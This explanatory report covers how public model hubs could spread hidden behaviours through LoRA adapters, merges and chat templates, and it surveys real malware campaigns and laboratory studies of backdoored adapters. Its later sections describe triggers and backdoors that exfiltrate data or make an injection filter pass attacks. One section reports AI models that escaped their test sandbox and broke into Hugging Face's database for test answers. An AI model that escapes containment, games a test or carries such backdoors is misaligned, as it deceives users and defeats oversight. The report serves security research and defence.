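# Public adapter-sharing hubs as channels for spreading hidden model behaviors

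## What do people share on model hubs, and how does it reach the models they run?

A model hub is a public website where anyone with an account can upload an AI model, or a small file that modifies one, and anyone else can download it. The company Hugging Face runs the largest. Much of the uploaded material consists of altered copies of models that large laboratories released, or add-ons to them. Developers build these files into chatbots, coding assistants and other products, usually without being able to know everything the files do. A publisher could therefore hide a behavior in an upload. People who downloaded it, combined it with other files and republished the result would carry that behavior into models the publisher never touched. How far the behavior could spread depends first on what the files are and how people share them.

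Hugging Face's public *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models in late October 2026. The first million took more than 1,000 days from March 2022, when tracking began, and the second took 335, according to AI World's *Hugging Face's two million models and counting* (2025). In September 2026, software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories (the hub's word for a project folder), according to a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's autumn survey, 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026).

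Few of these models are used much. 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), an article on the hub's summer survey, reports that 85.6% of models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study based on the hub's internal download logs, found 851,000 models with at least 200 downloads in August 2025, out of 1.88 million. That is twice as many as the later percentage implies for a much larger hub, so the two counts must define a download differently. In both, a minority of repositories accounts for nearly all use. A hidden behavior in a randomly chosen upload would therefore reach almost nobody. To spread, it would have to be in a popular file or get into one through a merge or a copy.

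### Weights, base models and fine-tunes

A language model consists of weights, which are billions of numbers arranged in tables (matrices), and a fixed set of calculations that uses them to predict the next word or part of a word in a text. The weights determine almost everything that is particular to a model's behavior. A laboratory starts with random weights and adjusts them over a very long and expensive training run until the predictions are good. When the laboratory publishes the result and others build on it, it becomes a base model, and any model or add-on made from it is a derivative. The Qwen family from the Chinese company Alibaba alone has more than 170,000 derivatives on the hub, according to 凤凰网科技.

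The most direct way to make a derivative is to continue training the model on new data, such as medical questions with good answers, which produces a fine-tune. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so the resulting file is as large as the original, about 54 gigabytes for a model with 27 billion weights at the usual two bytes each. An adapter is smaller because it leaves the base model's weights unchanged and stores only a correction to them, which the user's software applies when it loads the model.

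Nearly all adapters for language models use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a method that Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021. Take one weight matrix of the base model and call it W₀. LoRA replaces it with

W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

where B is a tall, thin matrix with r columns, A is a short, wide matrix with r rows, and α is a constant that sets how strongly the correction counts. The number r is the rank. Training adjusts only A and B. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, B holds 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers and A holds 16 × 4,096 = 65,536, which makes 131,072 in all, or 0.78% of the original. An adapter repeats this for several matrices in each layer of the model.

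This saving restricts the changes that BA can express. The product is a sum of r terms, each pairing one row of A with one column of B. The row measures how far the model's current internal state points in some direction, and the column adds a fixed pattern to the output in proportion to that measurement. A rank-16 adapter adds sixteen such pairs to every matrix it covers. That is enough to teach a model a style, a format or a specialist skill. It is also enough to teach a habit that appears only under certain conditions, because each pair measures a feature of the input and responds to it.

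Small adapter files take few resources to make as well as to send. According to the *Qwen3.8 Fine-tuning Guide* from Unsloth, a company that sells training software, training a LoRA adapter for Qwen3.8-27B needs a little over 36 gigabytes of graphics memory, or 24 if the base model is compressed, and full fine-tuning needs about four times more. A single high-end consumer graphics card has 24 gigabytes.

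### Merges and quantized copies

Anyone can merge an adapter into its base model. Since the correction BA has the same shape as the matrix W₀ that it corrects, they can compute BA once, add it to W₀ and save the sum. The fused model is no larger or slower than the base model, and it contains no separate adapter that a user could detach.

The same arithmetic lets people combine several adapters made for one base model. If adapter k has matrices Aₖ and Bₖ, rank rₖ and constant αₖ, and the person merging gives it a weight wₖ, then

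W = W₀ + Σₖ wₖ · (αₖ/rₖ) · BₖAₖ

Merging two adapters with weights of one half keeps each correction in the model at half strength. As a shortcut, some tools average the thin matrices separately. For two adapters with equal settings, the correction then becomes ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁), up to the common factor α/r. The last two terms pair one author's A matrix with the other author's B matrix, a combination that nobody trained. Users can also merge whole models with the same architecture by averaging their weights position by position.

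Merging requires no data or further training. People can do it without knowing what the components do, beyond what they learn from a benchmark score or a few trial conversations at the end. They merge because the result often has the skills of both components.

The other common derivative is a quantized copy. Quantization rounds each weight to one of a small number of values, so that it takes up, say, four bits instead of sixteen. A 27-billion-weight model then shrinks from 54 gigabytes to around 14 and fits on a good home computer. The rounding changes every weight slightly, but the model keeps most of its skills.

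Laboratories often leave the repackaging of their models to others, some of whom have become major distributors. Longpre and colleagues found that, among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, 16.4% of downloads went to lmstudio-community, an account that repackages other developers' models for a desktop application. DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory whose models drew wide attention that year, had 9.6%. Unsloth's account ranks third on the hub as a source of derivatives, behind Qwen and Google, according to Hugging Face's summer 2026 survey, as quoted by the analyst firm Constellation Research. A person who runs an open model at home has quite likely obtained it from an intermediary, in which case the contents of the intermediary's file are what matter.

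### From an upload to a product

Hugging Face's *Introducing harness adapters* (2026) describes a set of adapters that the company's own staff published in November 2026, and that went through most of the possible stages within a single project. A harness is the software around a model that lets it act as an agent by running commands, editing files and returning the results to the model. The team trained one LoRA adapter for Qwen3.8-27B for each of three harnesses. らぼまる's *Hugging Face、Qwen3.8-27Bハーネス別LoRAアダプター公開* (2026), a Japanese news item that quotes the post, reports that the adapter for the harness pi raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, from 39% to 55% and roughly halved the text it generated per task. Few users would turn down that gain, since the adapter is a small download.

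An adapter's repository typically holds a weights file, a configuration file that names the base model and the adapter's rank, and a written description. Once the author uploads it, other people's programs can fetch it by name. More than a dozen software libraries work with the hub directly, according to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*. The user's program reads the configuration, loads the matching base model and attaches the adapter.

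A company's operator can list approved adapters when the server starts, or the server can attach and detach them while it runs, which engineers call hot-swapping. With hot-swapping, one copy of the base model stays in memory while different adapters serve different customers or tasks. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, supports both methods. Red Hat, which sells software for running such servers, notes in a September 2026 post that vLLM leaves live loading off by default and that a comment in its source code reserves the feature for local development. Red Hat writes that the setting still turns up in production systems whose operators copied it from a test environment. It also warns against servers that fetch an adapter from a public hub each time they start. If the adapter's author changes the file, the new version goes live at the next restart without the operator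 deciding to deploy it.

People also share merges. 林 (2026), in *Hugging Face推微調技術 開源模型解題率飆破六成*, reported that the Hugging Face team combined its three adapters into one "super adapter" that works across all three harnesses. One team trained all three of those adapters, but other merges on the hub may combine adapters from strangers, and the person who merges them may not know any of the people who trained them.

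The team also released files in GGUF, the format that most desktop applications use for quantized models. These files are easy to run. The page for Unsloth's *Qwen3.8-27B-GGUF*, a quantized copy of the same base model, has instructions or launch links for llama.cpp, LM Studio, Jan and Ollama, which all run models locally. A small firm could use any of these programs to run a model behind its own coding assistant. Its customers would see the assistant's name and perhaps the base model's, but very probably nothing about the adapters, merges and conversions in between.

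### Why people load files from strangers

Research on backdoors in language models long failed to explain why anyone would download a corrupted model from an unknown person when Alibaba, Google and Meta give away better ones. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) argue in *LoRATK* that adapters give users a reason to do so. An adapter offers something the base model lacks, takes little effort to download and try, and can be quickly swapped for another if the user dislikes it. Most of the things people want from adapters also have no reputable supplier. The paper's main example is role-play, where users want a model to speak as a particular fictional character, and no large laboratory will publish an adapter for each character.

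On 8 May 2025, Liu and colleagues inspected the configuration files of the adapters on Hugging Face for four popular base models to show that people share adapters as LoRAs.

| Base model | LoRA adapters | Adapters of other kinds | LoRA share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1,836 | 73 | 96.2% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 896 | 40 | 95.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 796 | 52 | 93.9% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 783 | 67 | 92.1% |

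In total, 4,311 of the 4,543 adapters (95%) were LoRAs. A search of the hub for "LoRA" returned more than 36,000 results at the time. Given the hub's growth, the absolute numbers must be badly out of date by now. The share is less likely to have changed much, and the adapters that Hugging Face released in November 2026 are also LoRAs. The counts also exclude adapters shared in private communities, such as those on the chat service Discord.

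These upload counts show that people share adapters, but not how many people load them. The argument that users are willing to load them rests on reasoning about incentives and on familiarity with the community, which is plausible but is not a measurement. There is also some evidence that the contrast with full models is too sharp. In late October 2026, the hub's list of trending models included a modified, quantized version of Qwen3.8-27B from what looks like a personal account, advertised as "Uncensored", with 1.73 million downloads. That count includes repeated automatic downloads, so the number of people is smaller, but people evidently do download full-size models from strangers when those models offer something the original developer will not. The incentive that Liu and colleagues describe seems to be real and to apply to more than adapters.

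### Code, templates and weights

A downloaded model can have something hidden in its program code, chat template or weights.

Malicious code in a model file can attack the computer that opens it. Older model files use pickle, a Python file format that can contain instructions the computer executes while opening the file. Those instructions could steal passwords, regardless of the model's output. The newer safetensors format holds only arrays of numbers and their labels, so an attacker can't put a program in a weights file that uses it.

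The chat template is a short script that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads, with markers to show where the user's message ends and the reply should begin. The script can contain conditions, so a dishonest author could make it add an instruction whenever a certain subject comes up, without changing the weights. The user would see only the model's answer. Anyone who opens the template can read it, but few users have a reason to. GGUF files usually include the template along with the weights, so anyone who shares the file also shares the script.

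An adapter is a list of numbers, and, as Liu and colleagues note, nobody can find a backdoor by looking at them. The safetensors format doesn't prevent hidden behavior in the weights. The adapter in Red Hat's post, which made a model leak data, was an ordinary 35-megabyte safetensors file. Converting a pickle file to safetensors removes any malicious program, and replacing a chat template removes whatever its script did. Merging and quantization, however, operate on the weights themselves, so merging an adapter adds its numbers to the new model, whatever they encode.

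A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Liu and colleagues describe a hypothetical adapter that is good at answering questions and summarizing text, but smears a certain politician whenever a user mentions the trigger, which is the politician's name. A trigger can be a common word, a short phrase, a meaningless string that no one would type by accident, or a topic. In the Red Hat demonstration, which reproduced an attack by the security group originsec, the trigger was confidential pharmaceutical research, with no fixed keyword. When given two prompts containing such material, the model sent the data to an outside address and then answered normally. It did only what the user asked on two control prompts, one of which was a request to email a colleague. The demonstration is weak evidence of how reliable such an attack is, because it used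 only four prompts, a very small model, invented data and a mock email tool. It does show that a base model's good record is not a reliable guide to how the model will behave with an adapter attached.

A misaligned disposition is a general tendency to act against the intentions of users or developers, and unlike a backdoor, it has no specific trigger. For example, an adapter might make a model better at programming but also make it tend to give people harmful advice on any subject. This advice would appear in some share of ordinary conversations, so the tendency would stay hidden only if that share was low, the harm was subtle, or the people who tested the adapter asked only about code. The publisher may not know about it either. Someone usually has to plant a backdoor, but a disposition of this sort could in principle arise from careless training data and reach the hub without any attacker.

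## What has been found on public hubs so far?

Security researchers have documented hundreds of harmful uploads on public hubs, almost all of which attack the user's computer and don't change the model's behavior. The best-known exception is PoisonGPT, a demonstration by the French company Mithril Security. In July 2023, Mithril edited GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. The edited model otherwise answered much as before, and its score on a standard benchmark barely changed. Mithril uploaded it to Hugging Face under an account name one letter short of EleutherAI, the research group that had made GPT-J.

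The editing method used to make PoisonGPT adds the product of one column and one row to a single weight matrix. This is mathematically a rank-1 LoRA update to one matrix, about the smallest change an adapter can make, and it was enough to plant a false fact. Hugging Face later disabled the repository, and no victim is known. After more than three years, PoisonGPT is still the clearest example of a hidden behavior in the weights of a public upload, and criminals have preferred to hide their attacks outside the weights.

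### Malicious programs, 2024 to spring 2026

In early 2024 the software-security company JFrog found about a hundred models on Hugging Face that could run their authors' commands on any computer that loaded them. Most used pickle files. Some opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an outsider type commands on the victim's machine. A year later another firm, ReversingLabs, found two more models of this kind that the hub's scanner had missed.

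The Next Web's *The AI industry's model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026) gives much larger numbers. It reports that Protect AI, a company that scans uploads in partnership with Hugging Face, had flagged some 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious issues" in 51,700 models. This figure does not support the article's conclusion that the hubs are "comprehensively compromised", because a suspicious instruction in a file may be harmless. According to the same article, JFrog's newer scanner eliminates 96% of false positives, so false positives must have been common.

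The individual cases are more informative. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository from March 2026 that had a plausible configuration file but no model. In place of a model, it had a 10-kilobyte pickle file that connected the victim's computer to a rented server in Singapore. When the repository was discovered three days after its upload, it had 108 downloads, and every scanner on the hub had either passed it or not yet scanned it. The people who found it reported it to Hugging Face, which removed it. Automated programs probably made many of the downloads, since the account's name included the words "testing space" and people had little apparent reason to choose this copy of Qwen2. The other download counts below may also include many automated downloads.

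In May, a malicious repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list. The uploader had copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model almost word for word and added an instruction to run a script. On Windows machines, the script fetched a program that copied browser passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets, and took screenshots. HiddenLayer, the company that found the repository, counted about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours but considered the numbers almost certainly inflated (*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository*, 2026). 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names that followed one of two automatic patterns. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer's report, which identifies no victims.

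HiddenLayer also traced nearly the same script to six repositories that another account uploaded on 24 April. Five of the six had names advertising GGUF files, including one for a merge and one for an "uncensored" model. Whoever chose the names seems to have known that most of the models people download from strangers are derivatives.

On 5 May, Hala Ali, who runs automated scans of new uploads, reported a repository with two files named like LoRA adapter weights. When Ali loaded them in a controlled environment, they ran commands that identified the user and the machine, read system files and stored settings, and connected to outside servers. The repository already carried an "unsafe" flag, but anyone could still download it (Ali, 2026, *Malicious ML Model Report*). The report gives no download count, and the repository's removal date is not public. The repository's name described it as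 a test, and it may have been one. The harmful code was a pickle program, which a safetensors file could not have contained.

Other criminals have used Hugging Face as free storage, without pretending to publish a model. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) describes a malicious JavaScript package whose operator stored the malware on the hub and moved stolen data into private datasets there. In December, attackers advertised fake game cheats through 3,501 Spaces, small web applications hosted on the hub, according to *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware Lures* (The Hacker News, 2026). These cases are counted in statistics on "malware on Hugging Face" but don't show whether a model can spread a hidden behavior.

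ClawHub, a public registry of skills for the AI agent OpenClaw, is somewhat closer to the subject. A skill is a package of written instructions and scripts that teaches the agent a task. According to The Next Web, the security firm Koi audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones (12%), 335 of them from a single operation. That share is far above any credible estimate for models. Another firm, Acronis, counted 575 malicious skills from 13 accounts, according to VPN Central's *Hackers abuse Hugging Face and ClawHub to spread malware through AI tools*. Like a chat template, a skill can change what an agent does through text alone, but a reviewer can read that text.

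### The intrusion into Hugging Face

All of these attacks required someone to trust an unfamiliar account. An intruder who controlled the hub's own servers could in principle alter files that people already trust, including those in the small share of repositories that accounts for nearly all downloads. In July 2026 an intruder got into some of the hub's servers. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder entered through a malicious dataset that exploited flaws in the company's processing system to run code on one of its machines. From there an autonomous AI agent collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend.

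Five days after that disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had done it. The company had been testing their hacking skills with some safeguards switched off. The models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, used a previously unknown software flaw to escape their isolated environment, then broke into Hugging Face's production database to get the test solutions.

Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces, and it verified that its published software packages were clean. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* rightly calls such findings "bounded", since the absence of an unauthorized package does not prove that the intruder lacked the access to publish one. Undetected tampering seems unlikely here because the models were after test answers and had no evident reason to alter anyone's weights, though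 another intruder with the same access might have had other aims.

### Counterfeit models in the autumn

A campaign that began in September 2026 showed signs of real victims. Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* that the company Pluto Security found 31 repositories, under seven accounts, that posed as small test versions of Qwen2. The campaign targeted people who run AI models on servers with graphics cards. Some models need their own code, which Hugging Face's software runs only if the user turns on a setting called trust_remote_code. Users who turned it on for these repositories started a hidden program that mined cryptocurrency on their servers. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access.

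The most popular of the 31 contained no model. By 28 October it had 28,412 downloads, out of more than 32,000 for the whole campaign. Scanners from Protect AI and JFrog did not flag it because they checked for known malware and dangerous file formats and did not detect what the Python code did. Pluto found the first wave only because the attacker had left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope deleted the accounts after complaints, but 19 new repositories appeared within days. One copy of the main fake was still online when Pluto published its findings.

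Pluto estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000. It also saw nine machines, apparently from one cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator noticed. These findings are better evidence of harm than any download count, and they suggest that there were far fewer than 32,000 real victims.

The setting these attackers relied on has also had weaknesses. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) describes flaws in Diffusers, a popular Hugging Face library, that let a repository run code without the user's permission. Hugging Face fixed them in May.

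On 24 November JFrog caught an AI agent publishing fake models. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), the agent uploaded a fake Llama 3.2 whose files stole credentials. Fourteen seconds later the malware ran on the agent's own machine and posted the operator's keys to Hugging Face. Five hours after that, the same account published a second fake, which contained no weights, and the hub showed no warning for it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. JFrog found no data stolen from anyone else, and nobody has identified the person who directed the agent.

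### Poisoned chat templates

Other uploaders have used the chat template, which can add instructions that the user never sees. Pillar Security described this attack on GGUF files in July 2025 and warned that the template on a repository's web page may differ from the one in the file users download.

In 2026, Fogel and colleagues tested backdoored templates in the laboratory on 18 models and four inference engines, the programs that run models. Some backdoors stayed inactive until a trigger phrase appeared, and others took over an agent's use of its tools. The range of models matters because the attack needs no training or access to the weights and relies on the model's readiness to follow instructions, which developers work hard to increase.

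A small team could read all the distinct chat templates in Hugging Face's quantized models. By Pillar Security's count, the site hosted more than 180,000 of these models in January 2026, about 88% of them in GGUF format, but only around 2,600 had distinct chat templates.

On 26 November, Düzgün, a researcher who publishes under the name Malspark, scanned the templates in all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. The models had been downloaded 2,428 times by the following day. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) presents them as the first known use of poisoned templates in real attacks on the hub.

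The larger campaign came from a new account called Mir2k. On 22 November it created 14 repositories, 12 of them empty and named after models expected to appear soon, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). The other two held "uncensored" models, which were downloaded 1,488 and 458 times. The uploader had appended a Windows program after the weights in each file. The program steals passwords, records keystrokes and the webcam, and mines cryptocurrency when the computer is idle. Software that runs GGUF models reads only the parts of a file listed in its header, so it ignored the program and the models worked normally.

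The templates in both files were harmless at first. On 26 November the uploader replaced them twice, about nine hours apart (Faisal, 2026, *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*). The new templates contained an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a line of commands. A user who copied and ran that line would extract and start the hidden program. People who had downloaded the models earlier had the program on their disks, but not the template that would lead them to run it. A server that fetched the latest version at each restart, a practice Red Hat warns against, would have picked up the new template automatically.

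The second account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model, which together had 482 downloads. Their template contained a backdoor in the strict sense. When a user's message included a certain common phrase, the template inserted a false system instruction for an agent to download a script and run it out of sight. The attack could succeed only if the model obeyed and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

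Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 28 November, about a week after the first upload. By then, according to Faisal, the download count had risen to 2,807. On 29 November, a copy of one timdedid model was still available on Ollama, another site that distributes models for home use, and had been downloaded 173 times. Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, checked the copy's digital fingerprint that day and found that it exactly matched the malicious file's. Nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected, if any. Düzgün's headline refers to victims, but Düzgün acknowledges in the article that the number of downloads is not the number of people.

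The scan could detect suspicious text in a template and extra data after a model's weights. Hugging Face had 226,310 GGUF repositories at the time, so the five malicious ones were about one in 45,000. That rate covers only these methods on one day, and it excludes repositories the hub had already removed, such as the AI agent's 13 two days before. The scan could not detect behavior stored in the weights, and Düzgün did not look for any. The tool Düzgün released can rebuild a clean GGUF file, but it leaves the original weights unchanged, so any backdoor in them would remain.

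### The cases by hiding place

| Where the harm was | Cases | Downloads | Evidence of victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program inside a pickle file | JFrog (2024), ReversingLabs (2025), fake Qwen2 (March 2026), LoRA-named files (May 2026) | 108 for the fake Qwen2; no count for the LoRA-named files | None reported in 2026 |
| Script shipped with a supposed model | Fake Privacy Filter, Pluto's 31 repositories, the AI agent's uploads (which also used pickle) | About 244,000, probably inflated; over 32,000; no count | Mining income of about $5,000 in Pluto's case |
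| Chat template | timdedid | 482, plus 173 on Ollama | Unknown |
| Chat template and a program after the weights | Mir2k | 1,946 | Unknown |
| Weights | PoisonGPT, a demonstration | No reliable count | None known |

What a derivative model inherits depends largely on where the behavior is hidden. Merging one of the Mir2k models with another model would have combined their weights but left out the appended program, because merging software does not read it. A derivative also lacks the loader script unless someone copies the whole repository. It is more likely to include the template, which people often keep when they fine-tune or convert a model. Only behavior stored in the weights can pass to a merged model through the merging arithmetic, and there are no known real cases of behavior hidden that way.

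### No confirmed backdoor in weights

As of early December 2026, no hub, security company or researcher appears to have publicly confirmed that a malicious uploader spread a backdoor in a model's weights. PoisonGPT and the data-leaking adapter that Red Hat tested both came from people who announced what they had done.

Changed behavior in weights is nevertheless common on Hugging Face when the uploader discloses it. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the hub hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", which mean that someone has removed the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. These behaviors are not hidden, because uploaders advertise the removal, but they show that strangers can alter a model's behavior through its weights and find users for the result. All five models in the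 Malspark scan were advertised this way, and people who download "uncensored" models have little reason to be surprised by odd answers.

The lack of confirmed cases is more reassuring the more likely it is that someone would have discovered and reported a case if there had been one. If that probability is d, the absence of reports multiplies the odds that a case exists by 1 − d. A person who began at even odds should now put the chance that a case exists at about 9% if d is 90%, but at about 47% if d is 10%.

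There are good reasons to think d is low. Ali ran a suspicious file and watched its network connections. HiddenLayer read a script, Pluto had the attacker's backup files, and JFrog had the AI agent's leaked keys. Düzgün examined templates and the ends of files. None of these methods would reveal a backdoor in an ordinary safetensors adapter, which doesn't start programs or contact servers by itself. Researchers have built detectors that examine weights, but nobody appears to have published a scan of an entire hub with one. Such a scan would have to process a lot of data. By Faisal's account, the GGUF repositories alone hold 2.56 petabytes, an average of about 11 gigabytes each.

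Victims would also be less likely to notice a hidden model behavior than a cryptocurrency miner, which puts a visible load on the server. If a coding assistant occasionally writes an insecure line, its user will probably blame the ordinary unreliability of language models and would have trouble proving another cause.

A simpler explanation for the absence of cases may be that criminals don't need to hide backdoors in weights. The most popular fake in Pluto's campaign made money without containing any weights. Training a useful adapter with a reliable backdoor takes more work than writing a script, and the attacker then has to wait for a victim to use the trigger. This explanation applies less well to attackers who want lasting influence over what a model writes, or access to a particular company, and they would also take more care to avoid discovery.

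The record is some evidence against a crude backdoor with a common trigger in one of the hub's most popular models, because so many people use those models and discuss their faults that someone would probably have noticed it. The record is almost no evidence either way about a backdoor with a rare trigger in a specialist adapter, since the adapter's users might never type the phrase that sets it off.

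## How can a useful adapter also carry a backdoor?

Nobody has confirmed a malicious backdoored adapter on a hub, but researchers have built many in the lab. They usually train one adapter on a mixture of examples, most of which teach the advertised skill, while a minority pair a trigger with the behavior the attacker wants. The adapter often learns both the skill and the triggered behavior well, even though it has less than 1% as many parameters as the matrices it modifies.

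### Two functions in one low-rank update

Suppose a matrix in the base model receives an internal state x, the list of numbers that represents the text so far. The adapter changes the matrix's output by

ΔW·x = (α/r) · Σᵢ bᵢ (aᵢ · x)

where each row aᵢ of A measures one feature of x and its paired column bᵢ of B is what the adapter adds in response. If one row responds only to the trigger, then aᵢ · x is zero on every ordinary input and that term disappears. The other terms do the same work as in an honest adapter. At rank 16, an adapter that corrects seven matrices in each of 28 layers has 3,136 such pairs, so a few can serve the backdoor without crowding out the skill.

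Real training does not divide the rows so neatly, and both functions usually spread over many pairs. They can coexist if the trigger produces internal states that ordinary inputs do not, but this is harder when the states are similar. If a triggered and an untriggered input produce states of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.9, a row that points along the first responds 90% as strongly to the second. A row can instead measure only the difference between the states, but that difference is small, so the adapter has to amplify it greatly without disturbing anything else.

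### Why benchmark scores reveal nothing

Researchers describe a backdoored model with two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of test inputs containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants. Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs without the trigger that the model answers correctly. A successful backdoor has a high attack success rate and keeps clean accuracy at the level expected from an adapter without a backdoor.

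A benchmark measures almost nothing but clean accuracy. If a share q of its questions contain the trigger, the expected score is

(1 − q) · C + q · T

where C is clean accuracy and T is accuracy on triggered questions. When q is zero, the score equals C, whatever the model does when triggered. Suppose the trigger turns up in one question out of 100,000. A benchmark of 1,000 questions then has about a 1% chance of including it even once, and a wrong answer to that question would lower the score by a tenth of a percentage point. The attacker also trains the adapter on ordinary examples, which pushes C up directly.

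### The first experiments, 2024

*LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of this idea on the kind of adapter people share. It is the first version of the *LoRATK* study by Rice University, Samsung and others, and its base model, Llama-2-7B, is now more than three years old. The team trained one adapter to write code and another to solve mathematics problems, then made versions of each with one of two backdoors. One backdoor made answers about a certain politician negative, and the other inserted a retailer's brand name into answers about an unrelated AI company.

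The brand name appeared in 85% of the relevant answers from the coding adapter and 92.5% of those from the mathematics adapter, but never in answers from the clean versions. For the political backdoor, GPT-3.5 rated how positive the answers were from 0 to 100. The average rating fell from 73 to 30 with the coding adapter and from 76 to 32 with the mathematics adapter.

Adding a backdoor barely changed the adapters' task scores. On a mathematics benchmark, the base model scored 27.7%, the clean adapter 30.2% and the adapter with the brand-name backdoor 29.9%. The corresponding scores on a coding benchmark were 17.4%, 19.8% and 19.4%. The coding adapter with the political backdoor scored 22.0%, above the clean one, which suggests that differences of this size are mostly chance. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that re-ran the later version of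 the attack, also found a negligible effect on task performance.

The brand-name percentages are less precise than they look. They are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests the team used about 40 test questions. The gap between 85% and 92.5% would then be three answers.

The team found a larger difference when it deleted parts of the mathematics adapter. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which brings in information from other words in the text, and a feed-forward part, which processes the state at each word separately. The adapter made corrections to both. Deleting the feed-forward corrections cut the brand-name rate from 92.5% to 35%, while the mathematics score stayed at about 30%. Deleting the corrections to any one of the four attention matrices left the rate at 75% or more. This comparison is uneven because the feed-forward part is larger than any single attention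 matrix. Even so, most of the backdoor evidently depended on the feed-forward corrections, which the mathematics skill did not need. This result led the team to try merging one ready-made backdoor into many other adapters.

Liu and colleagues also loaded the adapters onto Llama-2-chat, which Meta had trained further from the same model to be helpful and safe. The brand-name rate was 60% with the mathematics adapter and 15% with the coding adapter. The mathematics adapter still improved the model's mathematics. Even the clean coding adapter made the chat model slightly worse at coding, so a user would have had little reason to keep it.

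### Which inputs set a backdoor off

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how these backdoors behave. Lelle trained dozens of adapters to classify messages as harmless or as prompt injections, which are texts that try to hijack a chatbot's instructions. A company might download such an adapter to protect its own assistant. The backdoor makes the adapter label any injection that starts with the trigger as harmless.

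On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights, training data with a few percent doctored examples produced an adapter that let through all 60 injections in the test set when they began with the trigger. Without the trigger, it caught 91.7% of them, and its clean accuracy was 95.7%. Both figures matched those of an adapter trained on clean data, so the adapter would have looked like a good filter in the company's own tests.

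The trigger was a citation of one particular RFC, a numbered document that defines an internet standard. To find out what the adapter had learned from it, Lelle put 42 openings in front of the injections. In the most heavily poisoned adapter, citations of other RFCs worked 96% of the time. Similar citations of other technical authorities, with the same kind of section number, worked 17% of the time, and rare phrases with no technical meaning worked 3% of the time. The adapter had learned to respond to the abbreviation "RFC" and largely ignored the form of the citation.

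Trained on the same data, Llama 3.2 1B responded to a different part of the trigger phrase. In the two adapters that learned the backdoor well, new RFC citations activated it only about a quarter of the time. Openings that began with the same letters as the trigger's first word, a common preposition, activated it 84–90% of the time. These included a nonsense phrase that Lelle had added as a control. Other openings activated it 6–10% of the time. Lelle does not know why the two models differed.

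The choice of trigger also mattered. Lelle trained more Qwen adapters on a longer trigger that used everyday words to imitate an administrator's authorization. It worked 79% of the time on average, and close variants worked 58–70% of the time. No unrelated kind of opening worked more than 3% of the time. Ordinary users are unlikely to trigger such a narrow backdoor by accident, and a tester who couldn't guess the wording fairly well would probably miss it too. The Llama backdoor is much easier to set off by chance, which increases the number of possible victims and the risk that somebody notices. An attacker who doesn't test the finished adapter thoroughly may not know whether its backdoor is narrow or easy to set off.

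### Where the backdoor sits, and what strengthens it

Lelle located the backdoor in Qwen 2.5 1.5B by giving a poisoned and a clean adapter the same 30 triggered injections. Lelle then replaced the poisoned model's internal signals with those from the clean one, one component at a time, in groups of four neighboring layers. If the backdoor depends on a component, replacing that component's signals should disable the backdoor.

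The poisoned adapter passed 73% of these injections before any replacement. Replacing the output of the last feed-forward matrix in layers 18 to 21 (of 28) cut the rate to 3%. For another feed-forward matrix, the best group of layers cut it to 10%. For the attention matrix that Lelle tested, no group of layers brought it below 47%. The experiment used only one pair of adapters, but it agrees with the 2024 deletion test, which used a different model, task and method. One plausible reason for the pattern is that the feed-forward part contains a step that works somewhat like a switch and can turn a modest difference in input into a large one in output.

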